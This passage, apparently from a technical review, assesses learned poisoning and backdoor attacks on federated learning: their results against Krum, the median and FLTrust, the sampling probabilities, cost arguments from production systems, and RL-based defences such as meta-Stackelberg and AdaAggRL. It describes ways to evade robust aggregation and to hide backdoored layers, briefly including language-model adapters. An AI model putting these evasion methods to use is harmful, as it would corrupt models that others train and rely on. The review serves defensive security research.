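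| Rule | MNIST, best older attack | MNIST, learned | CIFAR-10, best older attack | CIFAR-10, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median with clipping | 91.98 (LMP) | 42.50 | 60.48 (LMP) | 11.50 |
| Krum | 76.08 (IPM) | 15.63 | 70.28 (IPM) | 9.00 |
| FLTrust | 94.12 (LMP) | 43.75 | 57.86 (EB) | 64.50 |
| Clipping alone | 9.86 (LMP) | 49.00 | 10.02 (EB) | 8.50 |
| Median alone | 9.74 (EB) | 15.63 | 10.18 (LMP) | 9.00 |

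The extra computation makes a large difference against Krum and the clipped median. The learned attack was the most damaging on every dataset that Wang and colleagues tried, often by 50 percentage points or more. The benefit almost disappears when the server uses only clipping or only the median, because an older attack already brings the model close to random guessing. On MNIST, EB does this against the median using only the attackers' own data. Li, Sun and Zheng timed EB at half a second per round, so an attacker in that setting would have no reason to spend eight hours training a policy.

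The accuracies under the learned attack are probably less precise than the others. Several, such as 15.63% and 68.75%, are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that Wang and colleagues measured them on very small test samples. With 32 images and a true accuracy near 16%, the standard error is about 6 percentage points. That is too small to affect the comparison under Krum, but it makes the small differences in the last two rows meaningless for any figure measured on so few images.

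Their results also vary more than the original paper suggests. On IID MNIST data under Krum, accuracy was 68.75%, whereas Li, Sun and Zheng reported that it fell to about 10%. The shorter run may explain part of the difference, but the quality of the policy probably matters too. Li, Sun and Zheng found large differences between policies at two of the three levels of non-IID data they tested. If an attacker needs several attempts to get a good policy, the total training time multiplies accordingly.

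Other attacks work well without a training phase. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) presents FedSA, which steers the global model towards an accuracy that the attacker chooses. With 50 clients, CIFAR-10 data and Multi-Krum, federated training took just over an hour to converge under FedSA and about 38 minutes under LIE, a simple statistical attack. The extra 22 minutes or so is far less than the 20 hours of policy training for CIFAR-10, though the hardware and networks differ.

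Li, Sun and Zheng did not test the best constant settings, so it is also unclear how far reinforcement learning itself justifies the training time. Searching for those settings would have taken about as long, since the 80 simulated jobs that trained the policy against Krum could have been used to try 80 pairs of values once each.

### Faster hardware and software

If training ran ten times faster, the eight hours would become 48 minutes, or 40 rounds of 72 seconds. The 20 hours for CIFAR-10 would become two, just enough to finish by round 100. A present-day attacker could easily achieve this speed-up. Li, Sun and Zheng simulated the clients one after another on a single old GPU, and they point out that attackers can run many simulated jobs in parallel.

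*pfl-research* (2024), a framework for simulating federated learning, runs 7 to 72 times as fast as other open-source simulators. But simulating the honest clients took only about 0.05 of the 0.36 seconds in each training round against Krum. Even if this simulation took no time, training would be about 14% shorter against Krum and 7% shorter against the clipped median. Most of any saving would have to come from running the attackers' local searches and the policy updates faster or in parallel.

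Later experiments don't necessarily run faster. In 2024 tests by Wang and colleagues, one round of federated training under the clipped median took 1.56 seconds on MNIST and 4.47 seconds on CIFAR-10. The MNIST time is about 30 times Li, Sun and Zheng's 0.05 seconds, perhaps because the clients did more local training or the code was slower. At these speeds, 40,000 simulated rounds would take about 17 hours for MNIST and 50 hours for CIFAR-10, not counting the time needed to train the policy.

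Attackers may also be able to spend less time estimating data. Wang and colleagues reconstruct images on the server's side, where they need only a rough impression of each client's data, and stop after 30 iterations with 16 images. On the P100, 10,000 iterations took 100 seconds, so 30 would take about 0.3 seconds. Nobody has tested whether such crude images would be good enough to train an attack policy, but the attackers' own data were often sufficient, so the attack may not need two hours of careful reconstruction.

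Of the resources an attack needs, computation is thus the easiest to reduce. Faster machines cannot give the attackers more rounds in which the server samples them, or more global models to learn from.

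## Whether the attacks survive realistic conditions

In most experiments, 5–20% of 100 clients are malicious, the server draws ten clients per round, and the attackers know its aggregation rule. In a large deployment, attackers would control a smaller share of the clients, participate less often and know less about the server, and many of their clients would be phones.

### How often the server picks a malicious client

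Suppose that $m$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $n$ clients at random. The probability that the draw includes at least one malicious client is

$$1 - \binom{N-m}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n} \;\approx\; 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n$$

The approximation holds when the population is much larger than the sample. In that case only the malicious share and the sample size matter.

| Clients | Drawn per round | Malicious | Rounds with at least one | Rounds with two or more |
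|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 64% |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 67% | 26% |
| 100 | 10 | 8 | 58% | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 7 | 53% | 14% |
| 100 | 10 | 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10% | 0.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 (0.01%) | 1% | 0.005% |

If the server samples 100 of a million clients each round, it draws any given client once in 10,000 rounds on average. If 0.1% of clients are malicious, about 950 of those 10,000 rounds would include at least one of them, but each would take part only about once. They could still attack as a group if they pooled the models they received. However, only about 46 rounds would include two or more of them, so they could not rely on sending the identical updates that help against Krum. After an attack, the chance that any of them receives the next global model is only 10%, so most feedback would arrive after further rounds of honest training.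 A lone malicious update would also make up only 1% of a plain average of 100 updates, compared with 10% in a sample of ten.

Some experiments place a fixed number of attackers in every round instead of drawing clients at random. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* that if the server randomly draws ten of 100 clients, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious for a round to have a 99% chance of including at least four attackers. (The exact number is 69, since the server can't draw the same client twice.) They also put the chance of attacking in five successive rounds at 0.001%, but that is the chance for a single client. A group of ten malicious clients would have a 13% chance of having at least one member drawn in each of the five rounds.

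Small samples can also work against the server. When many clients are malicious, some draws will contain a malicious majority, which no robust rule in this family can withstand. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, derive a sample size that avoids this. If a share $\beta$ of the clients is malicious, the server keeps them below half in all $T$ rounds with probability at least $p$ by drawing

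$$n \ge \left\lceil \frac{\ln\left(4T/(1-p)\right)}{D} \right\rceil + 2, \qquad D = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{4\beta(1-\beta)}$$

For 1,000 rounds and a 99% guarantee, this gives a sample of 60 clients per round if 20% are malicious, but only seven if 0.1% are. In an experiment with 150 clients, 30 of them malicious, Allouah and colleagues found that training with a trimmed mean failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 clients per round. Tests usually use 20% malicious clients and samples of ten, so they give attackers some favorable rounds they could not expect in a large system.

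### Experiments with fewer attackers

Li, Sun and Zheng varied the number of attackers among 100 clients on MNIST. Their learned attack still did serious damage with eight attackers, whereas IPM and LMP had no meaningful effect even with ten. With seven, none of the attacks did much. The drop between eight and seven is surprisingly steep, because removing one attacker reduces the share of rounds that include any attacker by only about five percentage points. Li, Sun and Zheng used the same random sequence of draws for every attack, and another sequence might have moved the threshold, so eight is a rough limit for this set-up.

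Backdoor attacks need fewer malicious clients. The simulator-trained backdoor of Li, Wu and colleagues worked with five malicious clients in 100, and Yu and colleagues tested POLAR with 2%, 4%, 6% and 10% of clients malicious. POLAR had a higher success rate than the LP Attack and BadNets at every share. If the server chose clients at random, a 2% share would put at least one malicious client in about 38 of the 200 rounds. It is unclear from the description of the test whether some rounds had no malicious client, which matters a great deal at such low shares.

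In a second POLAR test, which is easier to interpret, Yu and colleagues had the malicious client attack every round, every second round, and so on up to every fifth. All the attacks weakened as the interval grew, but POLAR kept a comparable success rate even at five rounds, under both RLR and Multi-Krum. The LP Attack's success rate under Multi-Krum fell to about 80% once the client attacked only every second round, and under RLR the attack lost almost all its effect as the interval grew.

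Attacking every fifth round gives 40 attacks, about as many as random selection would give if 2% of clients were malicious. But random selection spaces attacks irregularly. At 2%, there is a 12% chance that no malicious client is selected in the ten rounds after a given attack. POLAR's schedule never left more than four rounds between attacks, so the backdoor had less time to fade.

### The argument from production systems

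The best-known objection to this kind of research appeared shortly before the 2022 simulator attack. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) argued that attacks with 20% or more malicious clients have little relevance to production systems. Google's keyboard had about a billion installations, so 25% would mean 250 million phones. They considered up to 0.1% malicious clients realistic if the attacker only tampers with the data on a device, and up to 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires taking over the device itself.

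The reasons Shejwalkar and colleagues give are mainly economic. A physical phone costs about $25, so even 0.01% of a billion clients would cost $2.5 million, not counting the work of breaking into the phones' software. An attacker could use a botnet instead, but would have to evade malware scanners and Android's integrity checks. The attacker would also need engineers to update the attack as the app's training tasks change, which happens frequently. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a team could use the same access to steal passwords or commit bank fraud. The changing tasks would be a particular problem for simulator attacks, because the attackers train each policy for a specific network and aggregation rule.

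Shejwalkar and colleagues tested hand-designed untargeted attacks on populations of 1,000 to 34,000 clients, with 25 to 50 taking part in each round. Under robust rules, including simple norm bounding, realistic shares of attackers reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 points on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer, they report a loss of ten points in one part of the paper and about two in another.

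The figures for plain averaging probably understate the danger, because they compare the highest accuracy the model reached at any point in training. A model that was accurate until an attack ruined it near the end would still score well. If attackers control 0.01% of clients, a random draw of 50 includes an attacker about 0.5% of the time, so the chance of at least one attack in 1,000 rounds is 99%. According to the paper, a single huge update is enough to ruin the model. The server could restore a saved version, but only if it detected the damage.

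The evidence for robust rules is stronger. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients, accuracy kept rising under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than 5% under norm bounding.

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test learned attacks. Li, Sun and Zheng, who cite their paper, kept 20% malicious clients as their default because earlier attack papers had used 20% or 40%. But their attack failed at 7%, and a share of 0.01% is 700 times smaller. Better planning seems unlikely to make up for that difference in an untargeted attack.

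The conclusion is less certain for backdoors, which the experiments left out. If attackers control 0.1% of clients and the server samples 100 clients per round, attacks would be about ten rounds apart on average. At 0.01%, they would be about 100 rounds apart. The backdoor of Li, Wu and colleagues lasted long enough to persist between such attacks, but only after 100 rounds of frequent attacks on an undefended server.

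The same paper raises doubts about whether operators would use the rules that learned attacks defeat most easily. On non-IID CIFAR-10 data from 1,000 clients, with no attack, accuracy was 86.6% under plain averaging and norm bounding, 84.2% under the median, and 46.9% under Krum. Few operators would accept such a loss, yet the learned attack was most destructive against Krum. Multi-Krum kept accuracy at 86.2%, but its computation grows with the square of the number of clients in a round, and a round can include up to 5,000 clients.

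According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, plain averaging was the only aggregation rule that applications used in 2022. Four years later, Chen and colleagues listed the features of 14 federated learning platforms and found robust rules such as Krum on three of them. Platform support does not show which rule any particular deployment runs. Still, if most servers simply average the updates, attackers hardly need a learned policy to succeed.

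### Fake clients and a 2026 retest

The economic argument assumes that every malicious client is a compromised real device. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, consider systems in which an attacker can also register fake clients. Houmansadr also co-wrote the 2022 paper, and both papers agree that services such as Google's keyboard are well protected against fake clients. Applications built on third-party software may lack that protection.

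Mozaffari and colleagues assume that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that one in 100 such devices runs the target application. An attacker who wants real clients with real data therefore pays about $100 for each, while a fake client costs $1. The researchers spread CIFAR-10 unevenly over 1,000 clients, drew 25 per round and aggregated with the median. In each row of the table, 20% of all clients are malicious.

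| Malicious clients | Cost | Highest accuracy during training |
|---|---|---|
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.61% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.29% |
| 251 fake, no real data | $251 | 32.78% |

The attackers used one real client's data to train a generative model, which supplied images for the fake clients. The attack then came close to its full effect for about 1% of the price. The fake clients in the last row used a cruder attack, which pulls the global model towards a random one, so the lack of data explains only part of their weaker result. The dollar amounts depend entirely on the assumed prices, but the experiment shows that a 20% share need not be expensive where registration is open. The large attacker shares in the learned-attack experiments are plausible again under those conditions.

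Chen and colleagues instead used few attackers and had them participate at random. They ran six hand-designed backdoor attacks, including DBA and Neurotoxin, with 100 clients, ten per round, and between 1% and 10% of clients malicious. The clients' data, computing speed and connections also varied. They measured success as the average over the last 10% of rounds, so that a brief peak would not count as a working backdoor.

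Under the usual idealised conditions, several attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. Under more realistic conditions, the results depended on the task. On Texas100, a table of hospital records, an attack called EdgeCase still worked consistently, but DBA and Neurotoxin did not. On Purchase100, DBA reached a high success rate at one proportion of malicious clients, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed. Several attacks remained strong on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Adding malicious clients did not always make an attack more successful.

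Sporadic participation weakened backdoors in these experiments but did not eliminate them. It is unclear how much of the weakening came from random draws, because Chen and colleagues also changed the clients' data and devices. The server used plain averaging throughout, and none of the attacks were learned. A learned attack that accounts for the irregular schedule might do better than the fixed attacks, but it would also have less feedback to learn from.

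### What the attackers must know

Attackers must know the aggregation rule, the sampling rate and the server's other settings to build Li, Sun and Zheng's simulator. A group of malicious clients could estimate the sampling rate by counting how often the server picks them, but the server's messages don't include the aggregation rule. A wrong guess can make the attack fail, as it did in the one test by Li, Wu and colleagues. Against FLTrust, the attackers also needed the server's root data unless those data were a biased sample.

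POLAR works without knowledge of the defence, but Yu and colleagues assume that the attackers receive the global model in every round. In a cross-device system, the server sends the model only to the clients selected for that round. POLAR can still work under this limit because each search needs only the current round's model, but it has fewer opportunities to refine its choice of layers.

Even the global model takes some effort to obtain. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model an app uses for its predictions is different from the one being trained. An attacker cannot study the model in training by using the app, and has to break into a device that takes part in training.

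### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates, helps a crude attacker most. The server can't single out a huge update or run Krum, Multi-Krum, FLTrust or FLAME, all of which compare or rescale individual updates. It also can't use ordinary norm clipping unless clients can prove the length of their updates without revealing them. If the server uses a plain average instead, the attacker doesn't need a policy that has learned to get past Krum. A learned attack would matter more if the server used a robust rule that works with secure aggregation, such as the geometric median of Pillutla and colleagues.

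Secure aggregation hides little of the information that a learning attacker uses. The simulator attacks estimate data from successive global models, which the server still sends out, and POLAR computes its rewards on the attacker's machine. An attacker that looks for signs of its update in the global model can still do so. The protocol would stop an eavesdropper from seeing honest clients' updates, but the learned attacks don't use those updates.

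It is unclear how many systems use secure aggregation. Chen and colleagues list nine industrial platforms, four of which support it. They criticise earlier attacks for assuming secure aggregation to justify enlarged updates, and they found that enlarging updates can noticeably reduce ordinary accuracy. An operator might then notice the attack from the model's performance, even without seeing individual updates.

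### Uneven data

Li, Sun and Zheng tested their attack at three levels of data heterogeneity, with five random seeds each. At the middle level ($q = 0.3$), the model's accuracy was low and nearly the same in every run. At $q = 0.1$, where the data are IID, and at $q = 0.5$, the results varied widely between runs. The results of IPM, LMP and EB varied much less, but even the weakest run of the learned attack did more damage than the strongest run of any of them.

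The variation was smallest at the middle level, so uneven data alone cannot explain it. Li, Sun and Zheng attribute part of it to unstable policy training. An experimenter can average over five runs, but a real attacker gets only one and cannot be sure that it produced a good policy.

Non-IID data do not always help attackers, although they make honest updates harder to tell from malicious ones. When POLAR attacked VGG19, Multi-Krum accepted 97% of malicious updates with IID data and 49% with non-IID data. On ResNet-18, average backdoor success under Multi-Krum was 95.87% with IID data and 91.24% with non-IID data. One possible reason is that most layers in a POLAR update come from honest training on the malicious client's data. If those data are unusual, even these layers can make the update stand out.

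The attackers' own data could be a more serious limitation, because Li, Sun and Zheng spread their attackers evenly over all groups of clients. Experiments by Mozaffari and colleagues suggest that a poor sample may be good enough. Their single compromised client had no examples of three of the ten classes and only one picture of an aeroplane, which the generative model mostly reproduced with added noise. The attack still kept accuracy down to 13.29%. However, it optimised each round separately, and a policy trained over 1,000 simulated rounds could be more sensitive to such gaps.

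### Phones and deadlines

The attacker in the simulator experiments consists of a set of compromised clients and a leader with GPUs. The leader trains the policy, so a compromised phone only has to apply it. Applying it would take about a minute on a phone one-tenth as fast as the P100, just within a 72-second round. POLAR doesn't divide the work this way, so each phone would have to run the whole search itself.

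Chen and colleagues describe rounds of fixed length, in which the server leaves out clients that compute or upload too slowly. An attacker who misses the deadline wastes a rare opportunity, and any extra work raises that risk. Attacks that wait to see the honest updates face a greater risk, because they cannot start until the slowest honest client has finished. This is another reason to doubt that IPM and the full-knowledge form of LMP could work as tested, and a point in favour of a trained policy that needs only the global model.

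Coordination also takes time. Attackers on phones in different networks would have to exchange messages within the round to learn how many of them were sampled. This would matter less at realistic shares of malicious clients, since a sampled malicious client would nearly always be the only one and could safely assume so.

*XFED* regards independent attackers as the more practical threat, arguing that silent malware can plausibly reach a significant proportion of real devices. These attackers would not need to send messages between clients, but they could not pool data for a simulator. As a compromise, an adversary could train a policy in advance and distribute it with the malware, provided that the training task had not changed in the meantime.

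### Consortia of institutions

In cross-silo training, a learned attack would avoid most of the obstacles it faces on phones. One malicious hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the participants, above the 8% that the 2022 attack needed, and it takes part in every round. It would also have proper computers and receive every global model. As a partner in the project, it might know the aggregation rule from the documentation.

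Shejwalkar and colleagues nonetheless consider model poisoning impractical in this setting. The members are bound by contract, and professionals maintain their software. An outside attacker would need lasting control of a bank's or hospital's systems, but most large data breaches are brief and involve only theft of information. A member that attacked its partners would risk criminal liability. They therefore tested only data poisoning by the members' customers or patients, and found no effect even under plain averaging.

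This argument is about how likely an attack is, and it provides little evidence of how well one would work. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well backdoor attacks work against 13 defences in a group of 20 clients. The attacks broke all 13 with at most four malicious clients, and some with just one, though the paper's own combination of defences held. The attackers were deliberately given unrealistic knowledge. In every round, they knew the defence's exact settings and saw all honest updates before sending their own. The results show that most defences have little margin for error in a small group, but the attacks did not use reinforcement learning, and a learned attack would have to succeed with far less information.

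No experiment by Li, Sun and Zheng or Yu and colleagues reproduces a real consortium. In Li, Sun and Zheng's experiments, two or more attackers often share a round. A single malicious hospital would have no accomplice and could build its simulator only from its own patients' data. The POLAR experiments come closer, with one malicious client among ten in every round. In a real consortium, though, the other nine would be the same each time, and the server could identify each member and compare its updates over the whole training job.

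### Language models and deployed systems

Li, Sun and Zheng; Li, Wu and colleagues; and Yu and colleagues all tested their learned attacks on image classifiers. The most relevant results for text come from Chen and colleagues, who found that several hand-designed backdoors still worked with few attackers on film reviews and news articles. Both tasks classify text, so the results may not carry over to models that generate it.

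Clients fine-tuning a large language model often train only an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the rest of the model unchanged. This would give an attack policy a smaller space to search, but POLAR hides a few backdoored layers among many honest ones, and an adapter offers fewer places to hide them. Estimating other clients' data would also work differently for text, because the method of Li, Sun and Zheng adjusts pixels gradually and favours smooth images. Experiments with image classifiers cannot show which of these effects would dominate.

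The evidence on practicality also comes from simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues took their limits on the share of malicious clients from surveys and discussions with experts, and Chen and colleagues based their list on what platforms support. Neither paper bases its estimates on recorded attacks against a running system. The 0.01% limit is therefore an informed judgement about the share of clients an attacker could control. It depends on how well a service checks that its clients are genuine, so it is not a safe assumption for a service with open registration.

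## Defences that anticipate a learning attacker

A learning attacker can copy a fixed, known aggregation rule and practise against it. The 2022 attack of Li, Sun and Zheng does this for up to 80 simulated jobs, but the practice helps only if the real server still treats updates in round 900 the way the simulated one did. A server can make the copy less useful by changing its rule during training or by learning its own policy.

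### Choosing the rule at random

In *MixTailor* (2022), the server picks its aggregation rule uniformly at random from a pool each round. *MixTailor* argues that attackers eventually learn a fixed rule, so it assumes they know the pool but not which rule is in use that round.

An attacker can still simulate a server that draws its rule at random, by drawing from the same pool with the same probabilities, but it can no longer tailor each update to one rule. How much this hinders the attacker depends on the pool. In the earlier example, four honest clients send 0.4, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.5, and the attacker wants the aggregate as low as possible. Suppose it must choose its value before the draw.

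| Server's rule | Attacker's best value | Average aggregate |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 2, then mean | −2 or lower | 0.40 |
| Krum | 0.485 | 0.49 |
| Median | anything up to 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Clipped mean or Krum, at random | 0.485 | 0.69 |
| Median or Krum, at random | 0.485 | 0.69 |

The clipped mean is most vulnerable to an extreme value and Krum to an inconspicuous one. No single value does well against both, so alternating between the two rules gives the server a better average result than using either alone. But the server would be better off using the median every time than alternating between the median and Krum, because the value that gets past Krum also does as much damage under the median as any other value could.

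*Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server* (2024) also keeps the pool of rules secret. Its convergence theorem requires malicious clients to be a minority in every round, and the error bound depends on the average of the rules' robustness coefficients, weighted by how often the server uses each rule. This average can't be lower than the smallest coefficient, so the bound is best when the server always uses its strongest rule. The bound doesn't account for the attacker's uncertainty about which rule the server will use, which is the only benefit of alternating in the example.

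Randomness also makes the attacker's rewards noisier. If it doubles their standard deviation, an attacker who learns from live rounds needs four times as many rounds to compare two kinds of update as reliably. An attacker with a simulator can run more simulated rounds instead.

The server can also choose its aggregation rule based on the updates it receives. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) has the server pick the most suitable rule each round if it has a reference dataset, and otherwise pass the updates through several rules in sequence. This is meant for attackers who switch tactics partway through training. But a known sequence of rules is still a fixed rule, and attackers with data similar to the reference dataset could predict many of the server's choices. A natural test for all these defences would be a policy trained against the whole mixture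 of rules, which is a stronger attack than one tailored to a single rule.

A 2026 game model gives another reason to randomise. In *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026), the server decides whether to defend and the attacker whether to attack. An attack succeeds with probability $r_A$ without the defence and $r_D$ with it, and the two sides pay costs $c_A$ and $c_D$ for acting. If $r_D < c_A < r_A$ and $c_D < r_A - r_D$, neither side has a safe fixed choice, and in equilibrium the server defends with probability

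$$\frac{r_A - c_A}{r_A - r_D}$$

The defender chooses to defend about 86% of the time when $r_A = 0.9$, $r_D = 0.2$ and $c_A = 0.3$. Each side chooses only once, so the attacker in this game has no earlier rounds to learn from.

### The meta-Stackelberg game

A server can prepare for the attacks it expects and then adjust to the one it faces, instead of randomising. Li and colleagues develop this approach in *Meta Stackelberg Game*. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower observes it and responds. The server is the leader here because attackers may be able to study its defence.

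The server does not know the attacker's type $\xi$, but it has a prior distribution $Q$ over the possible types. A type specifies each malicious client's objective (untargeted or backdoor), its method, and details such as the trigger and the target label.

In each round, the server's policy chooses three numbers:

- the length to which it clips the updates;
- the share of values it discards in a trimmed mean;
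- the strength of a post-training defence, either Neuron Clipping or Pruning.

The defence therefore adjusts the settings of familiar methods, much as the learned attacks do. Its reward is the negative of the cleaned model's loss. The server cleans a copy of the model every round to measure this loss, but clients receive the cleaned version only when they leave or after the last round. Withholding it also limits the attacker's feedback. A malicious client can test whether its backdoor is in the current global model, but it cannot test whether the backdoor would survive the cleaning unless it knows the method and simulates it.

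Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the server's policy, $\phi$ those of the attacker's, and $J_D$ and $J_A$ their expected discounted rewards. A standard Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium solves

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\left[J_D(\theta, \phi^*_\xi, \xi)\right], \qquad \phi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\phi J_A(\theta, \phi, \xi)$$

The server chooses the policy with the best average result across attacker types, assuming each responds as well as it can. The policy stays fixed throughout training, even though the updates gradually reveal which type the server is facing.

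Li and colleagues therefore let the server adapt. After observing a run $\tau$ of the system, it takes a policy-gradient step of size $\eta$:

$$\theta'(\tau) = \theta + \eta\,\hat{\nabla}_\theta J_D(\tau)$$

The meta-Stackelberg equilibrium puts the adapted policy in place of the original:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_\tau\left[J_D(\theta'(\tau), \phi^*_\xi, \xi)\right], \qquad \phi^*_\xi \in \arg\max_\phi \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[J_A(\theta'(\tau), \phi, \xi)\right]$$

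The server looks for the starting policy that will perform best after adapting, against attackers who anticipate that adaptation. Zhou and colleagues apply meta-learning to the attack in a similar way, but they treat the server's rule as given.

### Preparation and adaptation

Before real training begins, the server simulates a small federated system with ten clients. It generates the simulated clients' images with a model trained on 100 clean examples for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR-10. The simulated attacks include versions of the two simulator-trained attacks, one untargeted and one backdoor.

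In each of 100 iterations, the server samples ten attacks. For each one, it adapts its policy and trains the attacker's policy in response. It then moves the starting policy towards the average of the adapted policies $\theta_\xi$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\xi}(\theta_\xi - \theta)$$

with $K = 10$. This method, called Reptile, avoids the second derivatives that the exact gradient would require.

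During real training, the server keeps adapting for the first 50 of 500 rounds on MNIST and the first 100 of 1,000 on CIFAR-10. It does not have the clients' data, so it can only estimate its reward from the generated images, images reconstructed from the updates, and triggers recovered from the global model.

The defence needs both preparation and adaptation. Against IPM, a fixed attack, average accuracy on MNIST was 61.25% when the server prepared but did not adapt, 41.34% when it adapted from a random starting policy, and 89.51% when it did both.

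### What the convergence theorem covers

At the theorem's approximate equilibrium, neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$, to first order, by moving its parameters a distance of at most 1. The algorithm reaches such an equilibrium in $O(\varepsilon^{-2})$ iterations with $O(\varepsilon^{-4})$ sampled runs in each. Halving $\varepsilon$ therefore takes four times as many iterations and 16 times as many runs per iteration, or 64 times as many runs in total. Each iteration also needs $O(\log \varepsilon^{-1})$ steps of attacker training.

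The proof assumes that the game is strictly competitive, so whatever helps the attacker hurts the server. This is reasonable for an untargeted attack but does not fit a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact, because the server's reward is defined only by the ordinary loss. The proof also assumes that a policy with a small gradient is close to optimal (the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition). Li and colleagues cite experimental support for this assumption but acknowledge that it lacks a theoretical justification. Finally, the theorem covers the version of the algorithm that uses second derivatives, while the experiments use Reptile, whose gradient is biased.

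A further result bounds the difference between a policy's performance against an unfamiliar attack and its performance against the attacks it trained on. The bound grows with the total variation distance between the runs that the attacks produce. That distance reaches its maximum of 1 when an observer could always identify the attack by looking at a full run, which is likely after hundreds of rounds. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how the defence handles new attacks.

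### Results against learned attacks

On MNIST, average accuracy over 250 rounds was 86.52% under the learned untargeted attack, compared with 90.16% for plain averaging with no attack. (The paper's main text gives ten untargeted attackers among the 100 clients, but its appendix gives 20.) Accuracy was 87.21% under a version of the attack that controls one number instead of three. A restricted version of a familiar attack should be easier to resist, though Li and colleagues present this result as generalisation to an unseen attack. LMP with access to the honest updates is a better test because the server had not trained against it, and accuracy under that attack was 86.92%.

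Training against learned attacks helped the defence adapt to the learned untargeted attack. A second version, trained only against fixed attacks such as IPM, LMP and DBA, adapted slowly on MNIST and failed to adapt on CIFAR-10, while the version trained against learned attacks adapted quickly.

The next table gives average backdoor success rates on MNIST in per cent. CRFL is a defence that combines a norm limit with noise.

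| Attack | Krum | CRFL | Meta-Stackelberg |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFL | 82.57 | 42.53 | 0.86 |
| DBA | 43.92 | 21.50 | 22.56 |
| Learned backdoor | 99.01 | 89.94 | 21.02 |

On CIFAR-10, the server removed the backdoor when it knew the trigger and the target label and had prepared with the clients' real data. When it did not know the trigger, backdoor success reached nearly 50% by the end of training. When it did not know the label, the defence was unstable because the policy sometimes guarded against the wrong label. Recovering data and triggers during training helped when either was unknown.

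These tests do use attackers that learn in response to the defence, but the attackers stop learning too early. They train their policies before the first round, against the server's starting policy. The server then has 50 or 100 rounds to adjust to attackers whose policies no longer change. The equilibrium is defined with attackers that respond to the server's adapted policy, which is a harder test. An attacker that retrained after round 50 would be a harder test still, although it would need to work out how the server's policy had changed.

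### AdaAggRL

The AdaAggRL defence of Wang and colleagues assumes that an honest client's data change little between rounds. Rough training images that the server reconstructs from the client's updates should therefore also be consistent. Malicious updates do not come from ordinary training, so the images reconstructed from them tend to vary erratically.

The server reconstructs 16 images per client with the gradient-matching method of Geiping and colleagues. A pretrained network turns them into feature vectors, which the server compares using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of distance between two sets of samples. It converts each distance $d$ into a similarity

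$$S = 2\cos\left(\tanh\frac{d}{2}\right) - 1$$

which equals 1 when the two sets match. Each client gets four scores:

- the similarity between its current data and its data from the last time it took part;
- the similarity between its current data and the average over all clients in the round;
- the similarity between its earlier data and that average;
- the reconstruction quality, meaning how closely the gradient of the reconstructed images matches the client's update.

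A TD3 policy chooses the weights of the four scores and a cut-off. In a simplified example that leaves out a normalising step, suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, in the order above. An honest client with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 gets a total of 0.85, and a malicious one with 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 gets 0.43. If the cut-off is 60% of the best total, or 0.51, the server drops the malicious client. It also records a strike against that client, and each strike divides the client's weight in later rounds by a constant. The policy's reward is the fall in the global model's loss, the exact opposite of the untargeted attacker's reward.

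The table compares AdaAggRL with Krum, the median, clipping, the clipped median and FLTrust. It gives percentage accuracy after 500 rounds, with 20 of 100 clients malicious.

| Dataset | Best other rule, learned attack | AdaAggRL, learned attack | AdaAggRL, worst older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 73.00 | 96.55 | 96.36 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 49.00 | 95.59 | 96.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 63.00 | 83.37 | 83.98 |
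| EMNIST | 24.00 | 87.86 | 87.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.50 | 75.31 | 74.52 |

Under AdaAggRL, the 2022 attack does about as much harm as the worst older attack, with differences of less than one percentage point in either direction. The importance of this result depends on how well the attacker had prepared for the defence. Wang and colleagues first trained the attack against the other rules and built a temporary version of their defence to stop it. They then retrained the attack against the temporary version and trained the final defence against the retrained attack, but they did not retrain the attack against the final defence. The test should include that step, because a server that keeps the same policy for a whole job gives attackers a chance to study it.

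The obvious next test for AdaAggRL is an attack that Wang and colleagues themselves suggest, which optimises the malicious update while keeping the reconstructed data stable. This looks partly feasible, because the attacker can use its own past updates to estimate the similarity to its own history, although it would have to guess the average over the other clients. The learned attack already scores high on similarity to the global data, because its simulator imitates those data, but its score is less steady than an honest client's.

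They also report that AdaAggRL tolerates up to 90% malicious clients under LMP and EB. This is surprising because two of the four scores use the average over all clients in the round, most of whom would be malicious. They do not report the same experiment for the learned attack.

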